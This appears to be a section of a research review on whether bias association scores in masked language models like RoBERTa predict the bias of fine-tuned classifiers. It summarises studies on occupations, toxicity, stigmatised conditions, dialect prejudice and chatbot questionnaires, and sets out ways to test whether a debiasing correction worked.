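One study fine-tuned RoBERTa to name a person's occupation from an online biography, using over 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations with the pronouns removed. For each occupation, it divided the share of women the classifier recognised by the share of men. In another task, the classifier labelled Wikipedia discussion comments as toxic or harmless, and the study measured how often it wrongly flagged comments mentioning any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Jewish". The study compared this error rate with a score for how negative RoBERTa's suggestions were in sentences like "my gay friend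 is MASK".

The scores correlated with behaviour, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. But when Steed and colleagues changed the pretrained model, the classifiers' behaviour mostly stayed the same. The table shows how closely each altered model's pattern across occupations matched that of the ordinary RoBERTa.

| Change to the pretrained model | Correlation with original scores | Correlation with original behaviour |
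|---|---|---|
| Random parameters, no pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Random noise added (bell curve) | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Strong version of a bias-removal method | 0.87 | 0.96 |

A copy of the model with no pretraining favoured men and women in almost the same occupations as the pretrained model, so the biographies must have produced most of that pattern. The bias-removal method reduced the association scores, but the classifier still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones.

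Steed and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data explain most of the link between the association score and the model's behavior in both tasks. Their regression for occupations supports this. Once they accounted for the share of women's biographies in each occupation, the coefficient on the score went from slightly positive (0.043) to slightly negative (−0.068), and the share of the variation explained rose from 3% to 50%. Their toxicity results support the conclusion less well. Accounting for how often each term appeared in toxic comments left the coefficient almost unchanged (0.569 before and 0.568 after). With an alternative score that masks the identity term, the coefficient fell from 0.40 to 0.29 and was no longer significant.

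The toxicity task also provides direct evidence that pretraining can affect a classifier. Steed and colleagues removed all mentions of the identity terms from the fine-tuning comments. The pretrained RoBERTa still treated the terms much as before (correlation 0.93), while the copy with no pretraining did not (0.09). One classifier labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Steed and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned from the web that the word is often used as an insult, and that the fine-tuning data contained nothing to correct this.

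Balancing the number of men's and women's biographies in each occupation in the fine-tuning data was not a simple remedy either, since it hardly changed the classifier's pattern (0.94). The biographies probably differ in many ways besides the pronoun, such as the work they describe.

### Ninety-three stigmatised conditions

Mei, Fereidooni and Caliskan (2023) found the highest overall correlation, in *Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Masked Language Models*. They compared 93 conditions that carry a stigma in the United States, such as depression, illiteracy and a criminal record, with 29 that do not. They built sentences from a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure social rejection, including "It is MASK for me to rent a room to someone who has depression". On average, six models gave negative words a 20% higher probability when the sentence named a stigmatised condition.

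Mei and colleagues then gave short, plain sentences to four sentiment classifiers built on masked language models. All four classified "They are people who have less than a high school education" as negative. Bias in the models correlated with bias in the classifiers at 0.79.

This is good evidence that an association can still be present after fine-tuning, but a sentiment classifier is an easy case because its task, judging whether words are positive or negative, is almost what the gap-filling test measured. The 93 conditions also include lung cancer, drug dealing and being a sex offender. A classifier may label a sentence about lung cancer as negative because cancer is bad, without any bias against people who have it.

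### Comparing groups and comparing models

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the correlations answer different questions.

| Study | What the correlation compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues | 28 occupations in one model | 0.43 |
| Steed and colleagues | 50 identity terms in one model | 0.59 |
| Mei and colleagues | Probably mainly the stigmatised and other conditions | 0.79 |
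| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Versions of an embedding with more or less bias | Moderate in a few settings, otherwise absent or negative |
| Cao and colleagues | 19 models, association score | −0.58 to 0.73 |

Mei and colleagues had only four classifiers, so most of the variation behind their figure must come from the conditions. An invented example shows how a correlation can be perfect across groups and still be useless for comparing models:

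| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, bias score | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Original model, wrongly flagged | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Corrected model, bias score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Corrected model, wrongly flagged | 10% | 20% | 30% |

In both models, the score ranks the groups correctly, but the correction cut the score by 90% without helping any group. This can happen when the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data share the same prejudices, because the score then correlates with behaviour without causing it. A tester could reasonably use such a score to decide which groups to examine first, but not to choose the fairer of two models.

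### Dialect, character and crime

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case that trait associations and harmful judgements go together. They showed models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, without stating anyone's race. Some of the tweets were translations of each other ("cus they be feelin too real" and "because they feel too real"). They then asked the models for a trait, as in "A person who says '…' tends to be MASK".

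The study compared the probability of each of 37 adjectives from the Katz–Braly checklist after the two kinds of tweet. This comparison is the association score with the trait masked. The five adjectives RoBERTa linked most strongly with African American English were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". The adjectives' scores were similar across nine wordings of the question, which makes this result more stable than most in this field.

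When the prompt named the race instead, RoBERTa's top five adjectives were "passionate", "musical", "radical", "loud" and "artistic". A trait-rating test that uses only group words such as "Black" could therefore miss a strong prejudice that appears when people write in their own dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues used the same method for jobs and court cases. RoBERTa gave 84 occupations a probability about 8% lower, on average, after tweets in African American English (AAE). The occupations it linked with AAE tended to have less prestige, though this link accounted for only about 10% of the variation in prestige. For the court cases, they asked whether a defendant who had written the tweet "should be" convicted or acquitted, and whether a murderer should be sentenced to life or death. The table shows the results for speakers of AAE and standard American English (SAE). Stereotype strength is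 the average score of the adjectives that people chose for African Americans in 1933, minus that of the other adjectives. The figures for the first three models are averages over their different sizes, calculated for this report.

| Model | Stereotype strength | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death sentence, AAE | Death sentence, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
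| GPT-2 | 0.09 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| T5 | 0.07 | | | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.19 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

Only the first row comes from a masked model of the kind this report covers. (T5 also fills gaps, but by generating text.) The three models with both figures rank in the same order on stereotype strength and on the difference in convictions, but this would happen by chance one time in six. For death sentences, the order of GPT-2 and RoBERTa is reversed.

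RoBERTa's "decisions" also came from filling in a masked word. Hofmann and colleagues masked the word after "should be" and compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted", after correcting for each word's prior probability. They did not fine-tune RoBERTa on court records or job applications. The results show that its bias extends beyond adjectives to occupations and verdicts, which a trait test alone cannot show. But the experiments by Steed and colleagues give reason to doubt that a fine-tuned classifier would behave the same way.

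### Questionnaires for chatbots

More recently, researchers have studied whether chatbots' answers to psychological tests predict their behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 generative models established questionnaires on sexism and racism. They then had 16 of the models write reference letters for men and women, and recommend neighbourhoods in ten American cities to Black and white people moving there.

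Models that scored as more sexist on the questionnaire also tended to score as more racist (correlation 0.47), a pattern also found in people. But the scores correlated negatively with prejudice in the letters and the housing advice, so models that gave less prejudiced answers to the questionnaire tended to show more prejudice in these tasks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but filled women's letters with phrases such as "warm and generous spirit".

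Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about sensitive topics trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. This explanation would not apply to BERT or RoBERTa, which had no such training. The measure of behaviour also counts "communal" words as stereotypically female, and its list of these words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Letters about women may therefore score higher for purely grammatical reasons. Even so, the study is a reason not to treat agreement between two bias tests as proof that either one predicts behaviour.

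### Using the score to judge a correction

Developers also use bias scores to check whether an attempt to remove bias worked. In one case, fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on gender-swapped text cut its gaps by 56% to 98%. Gender swapping replaces words such as "she" with their counterparts, so "she is gentle" becomes "he is gentle". The largest gap that Shrestha and colleagues found for this model, −1.08, would shrink to −0.48 with a 56% cut and to −0.02 with a 98% cut.

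We would expect a fall of this size if the training worked as designed, because it targets the probabilities that the test measures. A model trained on both versions of every sentence equally often learns to give "he" and "she" similar odds whatever the trait. The change may be deeper than that, but we can't tell from the gaps alone.

The simplest further check is to compare opposed traits. In this invented example, the correction removes most of the offset and nothing else:

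| | Gap for "gentle" | Gap for "bold" | Mean gap | Difference between traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −1.00 | −0.60 | −0.80 | 0.40 |
| After | −0.25 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.40 |

The correction cuts the mean gap by 94%, but the model still links "gentle" with women more closely than it links "bold", and by exactly the same amount as before. If the correction had weakened the stereotype, that difference (last column) would have shrunk too.

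The tester should then switch to templates that were not used to develop the correction and group words that the swapping program did not cover. First names are a good choice if the program swapped only pronouns and nouns. If the gap returns for "Mary" and "John", the model has learned to treat certain words alike without losing the wider association.

The tester also needs a comparison model, because any further training can change the scores. The tester can fine-tune another copy of RoBERTa-large on the same text without the swaps, for the same number of steps, and repeat both kinds of training several times. Only the difference in scores between the two sets of copies is due to the swapping.

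Damaging a model can also lower its score. When Steed and colleagues added random noise to RoBERTa, its association scores shrank, and its accuracy on occupations fell from 86.3% to about 80%. A corrected model should therefore still prefer sensible sentences to nonsensical ones and do its ordinary tasks as well as before.

The most important check is a downstream task. The tester would fine-tune the original and corrected models on the same biographies, using several random starting points for each, and compare how often they correctly identify women's and men's occupations, one occupation at a time. If the corrected model still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female surgeons, the correction would have changed the bias score without reducing the gap in recognition.

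Gender swapping might pass this test even though the method that Steed and colleagues tried did not. Their method subtracted a bias direction from the model's vectors, whereas training on swapped text can change all the parameters. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tested a method closer to gender swapping. It trained a model on one task with a penalty for bias, replaced the output layer, and fine-tuned the model on a new task without the penalty. Steed and colleagues cite it as evidence that such training can reduce bias in later tasks. It judged success by how the final classifiers behaved on tasks involving hate speech, toxicity, occupations and pronouns. The same kind of evidence is still needed for the gender-swapped RoBERTa-large.
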